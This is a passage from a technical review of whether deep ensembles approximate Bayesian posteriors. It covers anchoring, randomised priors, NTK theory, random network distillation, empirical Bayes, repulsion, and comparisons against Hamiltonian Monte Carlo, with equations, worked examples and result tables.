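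Pearce and colleagues argue that real networks have many directions close to one extreme or the other. In a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, some units output zero over the whole range of the training data. Their outgoing weights do not affect the fit but do affect predictions elsewhere. Other weights can compensate for one another exactly. Both descriptions are reasonable for small fully connected networks, but Pearce and colleagues test the claim for convolutional networks only indirectly.

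They compared the anchored ensemble directly with the exact Gaussian-process posterior for very wide ReLU networks on the Boston housing data. The gap shrank as they added members and widened the layers, but some remained with 40 networks of 1,024 units. On ten regression datasets, anchored ensembles clearly beat deep ensembles on the three with almost no noise. Their negative log-likelihoods were 0.96 against 1.38 on an energy dataset and 0.37 against 1.18 on a yacht dataset. Anchoring is also nearly exact in the linear theory when there is almost no noise. On the three noisiest datasets, deep ensembles were level or better, partly because they also learned how the noise varied with the input.

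For classification, they trained five-network ensembles on pictures of clothing and counted how often each ensemble was at least 90% confident about unrelated photographs. The rate was 30.1% with no penalty, 11.5% with ordinary weight decay and 6.5% with anchors, so ordinary weight decay alone achieved most of the reduction. Accuracy on clothing was 89.0%, 87.8% and 88.0% respectively.

### Randomised prior functions

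Osband and colleagues put the prior draw into the output of the network instead of the penalty on its weights. Their interest was reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trying actions. An agent that has never received a reward can fit its data perfectly by predicting zero everywhere, and an ensemble of such agents may agree on zero even about situations that none of them has seen. Their remedy has four steps for each member:

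1. Draw a second network with random weights, p, and never train it.
2. Make a perturbed copy of the data, either by adding noise to the targets or by resampling the examples.
3. Train an ordinary network f so that the sum f + p fits the perturbed data.
4. Predict with f + p.

Training makes f cancel p's contribution near the data, so the ensemble members agree there. They differ far from the data, where nothing in training forces f to cancel p.

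In a linear model with a penalty on the size of f, this is the sample-then-optimise result in another form. In the one-weight example, the trainable part w minimises (ỹ − θ̃ − w)² + w², so w = (ỹ − θ̃)/2 and the sum θ̃ + w is again (ỹ + θ̃)/2. The method is therefore guaranteed to sample exactly from the posterior for linear models with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior.

That guarantee does not hold for real networks. The solution is no longer a linear function of the random draws, so Gaussian draws do not produce posterior samples, and the loss is non-convex, so each member finds only a local minimum. As written, the algorithm for networks also leaves out the penalty on f. Osband and colleagues say that the result is not an exact posterior and present the linear case as a sanity check. Antorán warns that the approximation may be "very crude" for networks. Pearce and colleagues note that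 wrapping each optimisation in an MCMC step is more accurate but takes more computation.

In the reinforcement-learning experiments, adding the untrained function worked much better than using an ensemble without one. It also worked better than penalising distance from prior weights, possibly because the initial weights no longer have to be both the prior and a good starting point for training. These experiments measured how well agents explored, and an agent can explore well with a distribution quite far from the posterior.

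### Infinitely wide networks and their two kernels

A network's output is not linear in its weights, but training makes it behave as if it were when the layers are wide enough. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, prove that as the width goes to infinity, gradient descent with a small enough learning rate follows the same course as it would on the first-order expansion around the starting weights θ₀:

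$$f(x,\theta)\approx f(x,\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

A very wide network can fit its data by changing each weight very slightly, and over such short distances the function's curvature does not matter. In networks with three hidden layers trained on 128 images of digits, the relative change in the first and last layers' weights shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the width.

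Two kernels describe an infinitely wide network. A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number that roughly measures how similar the model treats them as being. The first kernel, K(x, x′), is the covariance between the untrained network's outputs at x and x′ over random starting weights. Each output is a sum of many small random contributions, so the outputs at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. If the starting weights follow the prior, K also describes the prior over functions.

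The second is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018:

$$\Theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x',\theta_0).$$

The neural tangent kernel gives the change in a network's output at x when a gradient step changes its output at x′. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel is the same for every random initialization and stays constant throughout training.

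With squared error and very small steps, the output at any input x changes at a rate of −Θ(x, X)(f(X) − y), where X now stands for all the training inputs together and f(X) for the network's outputs there. Because Θ is constant, this equation has an exact solution. After unlimited training, a member that started as the function f₀ has become

$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+R(x)\,\big(y-f_0(X)\big),\qquad R(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}.$$

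Each trained network is its own random starting function plus a correction that makes it pass through the data. Averaging over random starts, where f₀ has mean zero and covariance K, gives the distribution of an infinitely large ensemble. It is a Gaussian process with

$$\text{mean}=R(x)\,y,$$

$$\text{covariance}=K(x,x')-R(x)K(X,x')-K(x,X)R(x')^\top+R(x)K(X,X)R(x')^\top.$$

### Why that covariance is not a posterior

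Matheron's rule also adds a correction to a random starting function. For noise-free data and a prior with kernel K, the posterior sample is the same expression with K in place of Θ:

$$f_{\text{post}}(x)=f_0(x)+K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\big(y-f_0(X)\big).$$

A posterior sample therefore needs the same kernel to set the initial random variation and to spread the correction from the training inputs to other inputs. In an ordinary wide network, K sets the variation and Θ spreads the correction. The linear model with prior variances of 1 and 4 had the same mismatch, since gradient descent did not make the correction that the prior implied. Lee, Xiao and colleagues conclude that the trained networks are samples from a Gaussian process but not from the posterior of any probabilistic model.

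The kernels differ because training the layers before the last one adds terms to Θ. The output is linear in the last layer's weights, and the part of Θ that comes from them equals K. Training only the last layer therefore makes the ensemble an exact sample from the posterior with kernel K, but leaves the earlier layers random. Lee, Xiao and colleagues mention one case where the mismatch also vanishes under full training. If the hidden units apply no nonlinearity and there are no bias terms, Θ is a multiple of K.

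The mismatch can be calculated for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no bias terms, scaled so that its initial output has variance 1. There is one noise-free training example with target 2, and the test input has the same length as the training input and is at right angles to it. The standard formulas give K = 1 for either input with itself and K = 1/π, about 0.318, between the two inputs. The corresponding values of Θ are 2 and 1/π. The correction at the test input is therefore 0.159 times the training error in the ensemble and 0.318 times the training error in the posterior.

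| Distribution at the test input | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior with kernel K | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Ordinary infinite ensemble | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Exact posterior with kernel Θ | 0.32 | 1.95 |

The ensemble's variance is within 3% of the variance of the posterior with kernel K, but its mean is half as large. The ensemble has the same mean as the posterior with kernel Θ and less than half the variance.

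### The correction, and which posterior it reaches

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, make the two kernels equal by adding the missing variation at the start. For each member:

1. Draw starting weights θ₀ as usual.
2. Draw a second, independent set of weights and set its last layer to zero. Call the result θ*.
3. Define the fixed function δ(x) = ∇f(x, θ₀) · θ*.
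4. Train f(x, θ) + δ(x) on the data without ever changing δ, and predict with the sum.

In the limit, δ is independent of the starting output and has covariance Θ − K, so the sum starts with covariance Θ. Since δ does not depend on the weights being trained, Θ still governs the correction, and each trained member is an exact sample from the posterior with kernel Θ. For noisy data, the method also adds noise to the targets and penalises the distance from the starting weights, as in the linear case. The extra computation and memory are negligible. Randomised priors without δ do not sample from this posterior even at infinite width, because K and Θ still differ.

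He and colleagues also prove that, in the infinite-width limit with noise-free data, an ordinary ensemble's uncertainty is never greater than that of the posterior with kernel Θ and never less than that of the posterior with kernel K. Whether the ensemble is overconfident or cautious therefore depends on which posterior is taken as correct.

Papers differ on which posterior results from exact Bayesian inference in an infinitely wide network. Lee, Xiao and colleagues give the posterior with kernel K, whereas a 2026 paper on random network distillation gives the one with kernel Θ. If a Bayesian neural network means a prior over the weights updated by Bayes' rule, its posterior has kernel K. The posterior with kernel Θ belongs to the linearised model, with a Gaussian prior on how far the weights move. The correction of He and colleagues is exact, but it works by choosing the prior to fit the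 training method.

Their experiments tested whether the theory holds at ordinary widths and whether more cautious predictions help. With networks of two hidden layers of 512 units, trained on 20 points from a one-dimensional curve, only the corrected ensemble matched the variance calculated for kernel Θ. For flight delays, they trained on the first 700,000 records of 2008 and tested on later ones. The corrected ensembles did slightly worse than ordinary ones when the test data resembled the training data, but better as the gap in time grew.

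The pattern was similar with handwritten digits. The corrected ensembles of ten made about 0.2% more errors on digits, but when the test also included letters, on which every answer counted as wrong, their error among predictions above 60% confidence was over 15% lower than that of the other ensembles. For small colour photographs, they had no clear advantage in a test that mixed in pictures of house numbers. The classification experiments regressed on class labels as numbers because the exact theory needs squared error. These results suggest that a wider prior helps on unfamiliar inputs, which would be useful whether or not that prior is the right one.

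### Random network distillation

Random network distillation uses two networks, a target with fixed random weights and a predictor trained to reproduce the target's outputs on the training inputs. The squared difference between their outputs at a new input is used to measure how unfamiliar that input is. The method needs far less computation than an ensemble. Burda and colleagues introduced it in 2019 to help reinforcement-learning agents find new situations. Zanger, Wu and colleagues prove in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) that, in the infinite-width limit, its expected squared error is exactly twice the variance of a deep ensemble.

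The proof follows from the formula for trained networks. Let e₀ be the difference between the predictor and the target before training. Gradient descent acts on this difference just as it acts on a network's output when all the labels are zero, so after training

$$e_\infty(x)=e_0(x)-R(x)\,e_0(X).$$

This is the random part of a trained ensemble member, with e₀ in place of f₀. The predictor and target are initialized independently, each with covariance K, so e₀ has covariance 2K and the final variance is twice the ensemble member's.

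Practical versions give both networks k outputs. Zanger and colleagues prove that half the squared error, averaged over these outputs, has the same distribution as the sample variance of k + 1 independently trained networks. When they replace the target with a function built like the δ of He and colleagues, the error is an exact draw from the posterior with kernel Θ, minus the posterior mean. Adding an estimate of that mean gives posterior samples. In a numerical check with ten training points, the differences between distillation and ensembles shrank steadily as the networks became wider.

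In the infinite-width limit, the ensemble's variance does not depend on the training labels. The distillation error matches this variance and cannot depend on the real labels, because the method never uses them. Likewise, the labels y appear in the formula for the mean but not in the covariance. Shuffling all the training labels would therefore not change how much the members of an infinitely wide ensemble disagree.

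### What the limit leaves out

The largest omission is feature learning. In a network of ordinary width, training changes the hidden layers to respond to whatever helps with the task, and different members can come to rely on different features. The infinite-width formulas cannot capture this source of disagreement, because Θ is fixed before the network sees any data. The proof for several outputs also depends on the absence of feature learning, which Zanger and colleagues give as the reason that outputs sharing all their hidden layers are still statistically independent in the limit.

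The argument that members explore different basins also doesn't apply in this limit, because the linearised network's squared error is convex and each member stays close to its own starting weights. Members differ because training leaves part of their starting functions in place, as it does with the unused weight in the two-weight example. The calculations therefore aren't evidence for or against Wilson and Izmailov's claim that retraining finds separate high-mass regions of the posterior.

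The exact formulas also assume full-dataset gradient descent with very small steps, continued indefinitely on squared error, whereas most classifiers train with cross-entropy and small batches for a limited time. The linear approximation holds for other losses, but the exact solution does not. How much these differences matter depends on the network. Lee, Xiao and colleagues found close agreement between the theory and ensembles of real networks, including a wide residual network, a common image-recognition design. Others, such as Chizat and colleagues, have argued that the regime is too simple to describe realistic networks. The papers by Zanger and colleagues and by He and colleagues both leave networks that learn features as an open question.

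## Proofs about ensembles of ordinary networks

The infinite-width formulas leave out separate basins, which much of the argument about ensembles depends on. Two papers prove results that allow for them. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) conclude in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* that a plain deep ensemble is not Bayesian, while Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) conclude in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* that it averages exactly over a posterior. These conclusions are compatible because Wild and colleagues fix the prior and Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues use the data to choose it.

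### Training as optimisation over distributions

Ordinary training looks for one weight setting with a low loss ℓ(θ). Wild and colleagues look instead for a probability distribution Q over weight settings that minimises

$$L(Q)=\int \ell(\theta)\,dQ(\theta)+\lambda\,D(Q,P).$$

The first term is the average loss of networks drawn from Q. In the second, D measures how far Q is from a fixed reference distribution P, and λ weights that distance. If ℓ is the negative log-likelihood, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ is 1, the minimiser is the ordinary Bayesian posterior with prior P.

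A network's loss has many minima, but L has only one as long as λ is positive and D is strictly convex. But Q has infinitely many dimensions, so Wild and colleagues represent it by a collection of networks, which they move so that the collection follows the steepest descent of L. This motion is a Wasserstein gradient flow, named after a distance that measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.

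The second term determines how the networks move. When λ = 0, each network follows the gradient of its own loss, with no noise and no influence from the others, which is how a deep ensemble trains. This case has no unique best Q, because if two weight settings tie for the lowest loss, every way of splitting the probability between them gives the same L.

### Where the members end up

Wild and colleagues' first theorem describes the outcome of training in that case. Let Q₀ be the distribution of starting weights, m₁, m₂, … the local minima of the loss, and Θᵢ the basin of mᵢ. As training time goes to infinity, the distribution of each member's weights converges to

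$$Q_\infty=\sum_i Q_0(\Theta_i)\,\delta_{m_i}.$$

The probability that a member ends in a given minimum equals the probability that its starting weights lie in that minimum's basin. The proof follows a single training run. The loss never rises during training, and it grows without limit as the weights become very large, so the weights stay bounded. The Łojasiewicz inequality, a condition on the gradient near flat points, ensures that the weights converge to a single point, and the starting weights that lead to a saddle point have probability zero. The starting weights therefore determine which minimum the member reaches, and the only randomness is in how they are drawn.

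The earlier example with two modes had this mismatch, and a second example also shows the effect of ensemble size. Random starts fall in basin A 80% of the time and in basin B otherwise, but A holds only 30% of the posterior mass. Networks in A give some event a probability of 0.9, and networks in B give it 0.4. The posterior predictive probability is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. The ensemble's expected prediction is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, whatever its size. Extra members only reduce the scatter around 0.80, from a standard deviation of 0.089 with five members to 0.020 with 100. About 6% of five-member ensembles would come within 0.05 of the posterior predictive probability, and practically no 100-member ensemble would.

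Wild and colleagues give a one-weight example with a deep minimum at −2 and a shallow one at 1. The starting weights come from a standard normal distribution, so half the members end at each minimum. With the same standard normal as the prior, the posterior has about 87% of its mass in the deeper basin, as calculated by numerical integration.

They conclude that a deep ensemble is "not a Bayesian procedure in any commonly accepted sense of the word". This opinion is still common. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes the method as "hardly accepted" as Bayesian, despite attempts to connect it to Bayesian inference.

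The theorem assumes that training takes very small steps on the full dataset and that the set of minima is countable, whereas the minima of large networks usually form connected surfaces. Wild and colleagues expect a similar result for such surfaces, with the outcome still depending on the initial weights. That dependence is not always an error, since in the noise-free linear model described earlier it makes each member an exact posterior sample. The theorem also concerns weights, not predictions. If the networks in A and B made the same predictions, having them in the wrong proportions would not change the ensemble's predictions.

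### Adding noise

To reach the posterior, Wild and colleagues bring back the Kullback–Leibler term. In the simulation this adds a pull towards the prior density p and random noise at every step:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla\big[\ell(\theta)-\lambda\log p(\theta)\big]+\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}\;z,\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

Here η is the step size. The method is called a deep Langevin ensemble. It uses the same kind of step as SGLD, but keeps only the final weights from each of several separate runs instead of many successive weights from one run. Wherever a member starts, its distribution converges to a density proportional to exp(−ℓ(θ)/λ) p(θ), which is the posterior when λ = 1. In the example with basins A and B, the members would eventually divide 30/70.

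This can take too long, because members need noise to cross the barrier between basins, and the expected wait grows exponentially with the barrier's height. In the one-weight example, the barrier is only about 0.2 nats high from the shallow side and 2.2 from the deep side, so members cross easily. In a network, a barrier of just 0.01 nats per example adds up to 500 nats over 50,000 examples, and a wait of order e⁵⁰⁰ is impractical. Wild and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has derived convergence rates that apply to posteriors with so many modes.

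### Adding repulsion

D'Angelo and Fortuin leave out the noise and make the members push one another apart. Member i follows

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i+\epsilon\left(\nabla\log p(w_i\mid D)-\frac{\sum_j\nabla_{w_i}k(w_i,w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i,w_j)}\right),\qquad k(w,w')=e^{-\|w-w'\|^2/h}.$$

The first term pulls the member towards high posterior density, as in ordinary training. The fraction estimates the direction in which the members become more crowded, and the minus sign moves the member the opposite way. If the members were already distributed according to the posterior, the two terms would cancel and the members would stop moving. The estimate becomes exact only with infinitely many members, so the proof of convergence to the posterior holds only in that limit.

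A practical ensemble can be far from the limit. Take the earlier single-peak posterior, which has mean 0.8 and variance 0.2. Every ordinary member ends at 0.8, so an ordinary ensemble has zero variance. With two repelling members and h = 0.2, the forces balance when the members are at about 0.57 and 1.03. Their variance is 0.055, about a quarter of the correct value. No other choice of h does noticeably better, and with h of 0.4 or more the two members collapse onto the same point.

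Repulsion between weights can also fail to make the members' predictions differ, since very different weights can compute the same function. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also tried a version that compares the members' outputs on a batch of training inputs and converts the repulsion between outputs into updates to the weights. On a one-dimensional regression problem with two clusters of data, only the output-based methods became uncertain between the clusters, and their predictions closely resembled those from HMC. Plain ensembles and weight-based repulsion were overconfident there.

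The gains were smaller and less consistent on image classification. In the table, each range covers three ways of estimating the repulsion. The detection rows give the AUROC for telling unfamiliar images from test images. Disagreement is the spread of the members' predictions.

| Test | Plain ensemble | Repulsion between weights | Repulsion between outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images: accuracy (%) | 91.12 | 91.20–91.31 | 91.19–91.26 |
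| Clothing images: negative log-likelihood | 0.129 | 0.128–0.130 | 0.124–0.125 |
| Clothing images: detection by entropy | 0.958 | 0.960–0.968 | 0.969–0.971 |
| CIFAR-10: accuracy (%) | 85.55 | 85.64–85.90 | 84.76–84.89 |
| CIFAR-10: negative log-likelihood | 0.277 | 0.275–0.276 | 0.282–0.288 |
| CIFAR-10: detection by entropy | 0.843 | 0.832–0.838 | 0.791–0.795 |
| CIFAR-10: detection by disagreement | 0.736 | 0.725–0.735 | 0.752–0.758 |

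Output-based repulsion, the version that came closest to HMC on the small problems, helped on the clothing images. On CIFAR-10 it increased disagreement but lowered accuracy, and it was worse than a plain ensemble on most measures. The plain ensemble was best at detecting unfamiliar images by entropy.

Stein variational gradient descent, an older related method, also averages the posterior gradients of neighbouring members. D'Angelo and Fortuin argue that this averaging can mislead in high dimensions, and *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the concern. Stein variational gradient descent did no better than the plain ensemble on CIFAR-10.

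Wild and colleagues get repulsion in a different way, by choosing the squared maximum mean discrepancy as D, which grows when networks drawn from Q are too similar. Repulsion alone does not guarantee convergence, because the members can settle into many different arrangements, so Wild and colleagues combine it with the Langevin noise. They prove that this "deep repulsive Langevin ensemble" converges to the unique minimiser of its objective as both the number of members and the training time go to infinity. The minimiser has no known formula, and it differs from the Bayesian posterior because the objective has an extra term.

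### Why the repaired methods rarely win

Wild and colleagues compared plain, Langevin and repulsive ensembles on eight regression datasets, using five small networks per ensemble. The plain ensemble had the lowest negative log-likelihood on three datasets, the Langevin ensemble on three and the repulsive ensemble on two. The differences were sometimes large. On protein data, the plain ensemble scored 11.2, the Langevin ensemble 43.2 and the repulsive ensemble 48.8. On wine data, the repulsive ensemble scored 7.1 and the plain ensemble 14.7.

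The experiment is a weak test of the theory. The Langevin ensembles used the same λ for every dataset, although under Bayes' rule λ depends on the number of examples and the noise, so their target was not the ordinary posterior. The baselines were also poor. The plain ensembles scored 2.83 on the energy data and 2.20 on the yacht data, far worse than the deep ensembles Pearce and colleagues had tested, probably because those networks also learned the noise variance.

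Wild and colleagues' explanation is more informative than the scores. They built a one-weight loss with 2,000 equal minima and trained 20 members by each method from the same starting points. All three methods put the members in the same minima at almost the same positions, and 16 of the 20 were alone in theirs. (With random starts, all 20 would be in separate minima about nine times in ten, so the count of 16 may reflect wide histogram bins.) Noise makes a member jitter around its minimum without leaving it, and repulsion has almost no effect on members that are already far apart. Adding noise or repulsion therefore changes little when there are far more minima than members.

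This explains why the repairs improve results so little, but it does not show that a plain ensemble is close to the posterior. All three methods sampled the minima in the proportions set by the starting weights, so in a case like basins A and B they would all make the same error. McAfee and Barnes also attribute the lack of improvement to the abundance of modes.

Repulsion should matter more where training keeps finding the same function, as in the single-peak example, and there is some evidence of this from physics. *Repulsive Ensembles for Bayesian Inference in Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks trained to satisfy a differential equation, which restricts the functions they can learn. Repulsion improved the results significantly, and the predictions agreed well with Monte Carlo baselines where these were available. Repulsion worked best when it was also applied to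 the equation's unknown parameters. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) lists further uses of repulsion in particle physics and cosmology, but still counts plain ensembles among the most widely used methods.

### A prior learned from the data

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues start from empirical Bayes, a family of methods that learn the prior from the data. Their version picks the prior π that gives the observed data the highest probability on average, which means maximising the marginal likelihood, the denominator in Bayes' rule. They allow any distribution over weights as the prior. The argument then takes three steps:

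1. An average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged. The marginal likelihood is therefore highest when π puts all its probability on Θ*, the set of weights with the maximum likelihood.
2. The likelihood is the same constant everywhere on Θ*. Multiplying the prior by a constant and rescaling gives back the prior, so the posterior equals the prior.
3. Ensemble members trained by maximum likelihood are points in Θ*. Equal weights on those points form one of the best priors, and this prior is its own posterior, so the ensemble's average is an exact posterior predictive.

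Three possible weight settings are enough to check this. Suppose the data have probabilities of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01 under these settings. An even prior gives a marginal likelihood of 0.0167 and a posterior of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The prior (0.5, 0.5, 0) raises the marginal likelihood to 0.02, the highest possible value, and the posterior equals the prior.

The formal proof uses the objective that variational inference maximises, which is the expected log-likelihood under an approximate posterior q minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the prior π. If π can be any distribution, setting it equal to q makes the divergence zero, and the remaining term is highest when q puts all its probability on Θ*.

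### What the proof does not rule out

In the same example, the priors (1, 0, 0) and (0.9, 0.1, 0) also have a marginal likelihood of 0.02 and are their own posteriors. The first corresponds to a single trained network, which by this argument performs exact Bayesian averaging with no epistemic uncertainty. The proof therefore gives no reason to prefer five networks to one, or equal weights to unequal ones, although Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues present it as an explanation of why ensembles perform well. The argument would also apply to a network that fits the training data perfectly and predicts nonsense everywhere else.

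The proof also requires the likelihood to reach a maximum, and for common networks it does not. If a classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its last layer pushes the probabilities of the correct labels closer to 1 without reaching it, so no weights maximize the likelihood. In the regression recipe with a learned variance, the likelihood can grow without limit as the network fits a point exactly and shrinks its variance there. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues note that the assumption holds if the weights are bounded, for instance by clipping them, but ordinary ensembles usually train without such a bound.

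Even where a maximum exists, equal weighting is an exact posterior average only if all members reach exactly the same loss. Real members stop at slightly different losses, so strictly maximising the marginal likelihood would select the single best member and discard the rest.

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues concede that infinitely many priors are equally good by their criterion, that the criterion does not identify the one with the best uncertainty estimates, and that all of them may be "too strong" because they make Bayesian inference trivial. They connect this to evidence that a single larger network can match an ensemble. They suggest looking for the most diverse of the optimal priors, or for one that concentrates near Θ* without lying exactly on it.

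Villecroze, Wang and Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *Last Layer Empirical Bayes*, tried the second suggestion. They trained a network normally, discarded its last layer, and learned a distribution over that layer's weights that maximised the expected log-likelihood. They represented the distribution with a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns simple random noise into a more complicated distribution. The flow's invertibility discourages the distribution from collapsing to a single point, which they point out would only recover an ordinary trained network.

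The method performed about as well as others that need similar computation, but not consistently better, and it fell short of ensembles of five. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 92.85%, against 92.82% for a single network and 94.82% for the ensemble. It also trailed the ensemble on three of four tests of detecting unfamiliar images, with the widest gap on clothing images (0.72 against 0.84). It beat the ensemble, 0.94 to 0.91, only on CIFAR-10 with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. Villecroze and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the simplifications that made the method practical to run, so the result is weak evidence against learned priors in general. Still, learning such a prior directly has not yet matched an ensemble's performance.

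### The frequentist reading

Jain and Bates ask what the spread of an ensemble estimates if no prior enters at all. A frequentist measures uncertainty by how much the result would change if the data were drawn again. With many examples, this agrees with the Bayesian answer. A classical result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, implies that under its conditions the posterior becomes a Gaussian around the best-fitting weights and the influence of the prior fades. Its width is the same as the spread of the best-fitting weights over repeated datasets. Jain and Bates use this to derive the leading term of the epistemic uncertainty at a test input:

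$$I\approx\frac{1}{2n}\sum_k\frac{\sigma_k^2}{p_k}.$$

Here n is the number of training examples, p_k is the true probability of class k, and σ_k²/n is the variance of the model's estimate of p_k. The uncertainty therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

Every member of an ensemble trains on the same data, so the ensemble cannot measure this spread directly. The bootstrap can, and its estimate has the two parts described earlier, one from resampling the data and one from the training seed. To measure both parts, Jain and Bates trained an ensemble on each of many reweighted datasets. The first two columns of numbers are slopes of fitted lines, and the last combines them into the ensemble's approximate share of the full bootstrap estimate.

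| Task | Resampling part ÷ seed part | Ensemble estimate ÷ seed part | Ensemble as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 0.11 | 0.98 | 88% |
| ImageNet | 0.30 | 0.92 | 71% |
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.88 | 64% |
| Skin lesions (900 training images) | 0.66 | 0.84 | 51% |

The ensemble also ranked test inputs in nearly the same order as the seed part did, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, but it missed about half of the total in the task with the least data, where epistemic uncertainty tends to matter most.

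The theorem supports ensembles less than these figures suggest. It assumes a single correct setting of the weights, as mentioned earlier, and that training finds the best fit. Under those conditions every seed would lead to essentially the same weights, and the variation due to seeds would vanish. In the single-peak example, the best estimate of the unknown mean would have variance 0.25 across fresh datasets of four observations, close to the posterior variance of 0.2, but would not vary across seeds. In the experiments, most of the variation comes from seeds, so the networks are far from meeting the theorem's conditions. The ensemble captures this variation across seeds, which the theorem does not link to the posterior.

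### How the prior decides the verdict

Whether the ensemble's 80/20 split between basins A and B is correct depends on the prior. If the prior is fixed and implies a posterior split of 30/70, the ensemble is wrong, and adding members will not correct it. If the prior is fitted to the data and both minima fit equally well, an 80/20 prior is optimal and gives an 80/20 posterior, but the same is true of 30/70 and 100/0. In the frequentist theory, the prior hardly matters because there are enough data to overwhelm it, but with that much data there is only one basin to find.

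Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues also attribute their disagreement with Wild and colleagues to the difference between a fixed and a learned prior. They say, less accurately, that Wild and colleagues consider an ensemble Bayesian only if its members train jointly with a term that encourages diversity. Wild and colleagues' Langevin ensembles need only noise to be Bayesian, and their members never interact.

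A fixed prior sets the model's assumptions before the data arrive, including how uncertain it should be where there are no data, so its predictions can be checked against those assumptions. The learned prior is chosen after training to agree with whatever the networks did, so any ensemble of equally well-fitting networks would pass the check. The result of Wild and colleagues is therefore more useful for judging whether an ensemble approximates a particular Bayesian model.

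It still does not give the size of the error. In the example, the ensemble predicted 0.80 where the posterior predictive was 0.55, because networks in the two basins disagreed strongly, predicting 0.9 and 0.4. Had they predicted 0.7 and 0.6, the ensemble would have given 0.68 and the posterior predictive 0.63. The gap depends on how different the functions in the basins are and on how far the starting proportions are from the posterior masses. For real networks, both have to be measured.

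## Ensembles compared with a posterior sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Measuring how far an ensemble is from the posterior predictive requires a near-exact version of that distribution. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) produced one for a modern image-recognition network in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* by running HMC with far more computation than anyone would use in practice. Most later measurements use their samples.

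### How HMC draws a sample

HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape whose height is the negative log posterior, so probable weights lie in the valleys. Each iteration gives the particle a random momentum and simulates its motion in many small steps. Each step adjusts the momentum by half a step along the gradient of the log posterior, moves the weights along the momentum, and adjusts the momentum by another half step. Exact motion would conserve the total energy, which is height plus kinetic energy. The finite steps introduce an error ΔH in this total, which HMC corrects for by accepting the end point with probability min(1, e^(−ΔH)) and otherwise keeping the starting weights.

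Every small step needs a gradient over the whole dataset, which takes as much computation as one epoch (one pass through the training data). Short trajectories would make successive samples nearly identical, so Izmailov and colleagues chose a length of π/2 times the prior's standard deviation, which would give independent samples if the posterior were a Gaussian as wide as the prior. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of 10⁻⁵, one sample takes 70,248 steps. Larger steps would save computation, but the average acceptance probability fell from 72% at that step size to 12.5% at one 50 times larger.

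### The experiment

The main experiment trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Three Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chains started from different random weights, and each discarded its first 50 samples and kept the next 240. Each sample took 70,248 epochs, or about an hour on 512 TPUs (Google's machine-learning chips), so the three chains took about 61 million epochs in total. The 50-member ensemble used for comparison took 25,000 epochs, about 2,400 times fewer.

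The setup departs from ordinary practice in some details so that the posterior is well defined. The networks were trained without data augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images) because randomly altered images do not give a valid likelihood. They also used a normalisation method that treats each image separately, because batch normalisation makes the prediction for one image depend on the others in its batch. The chains and all the methods compared with them were trained on the same 40,960 of the 50,000 images, a number that divides evenly among the devices.

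### Agreement and total variation

Agreement is the share of test images on which two methods put the same class first. Total variation compares the full probabilities. For n test images, with p̂ for HMC's averaged forecast and p for the other method's, it is

$$\text{total variation}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac12\sum_j\big|\hat p(j\mid x_i)-p(j\mid x_i)\big|.$$

Total variation is 0 for identical forecasts and 1 for forecasts that give no probability to any of the same classes. Suppose HMC gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and an ensemble gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. They agree on the top class, and the total variation is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. Forecasts of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) disagree on the top class although their total variation is only 0.02, so each measure can show a difference where the other shows little or none.

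The corrupted images in the table come from CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts added. The figures for them are averages over 16 corruptions at five intensities. Accuracy and agreement are in percent. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two combined.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Agreement, clean | Total variation, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted | Total variation, corrupted |
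|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain | 89.64 | 94.01 | 0.074 | 70.91 | 86.00 | 0.133 |
| One trained network | 83.44 | 85.48 | 0.190 | 71.04 | 72.01 | 0.334 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.49 | 91.52 | 0.115 | 76.99 | 79.29 | 0.220 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.45 | 88.75 | 0.136 | 75.40 | 75.47 | 0.245 |
| SGLD | 89.32 | 91.54 | 0.110 | 78.80 | 77.99 | 0.214 |
| SGHMC | 89.38 | 91.98 | 0.109 | 78.20 | 78.98 | 0.203 |
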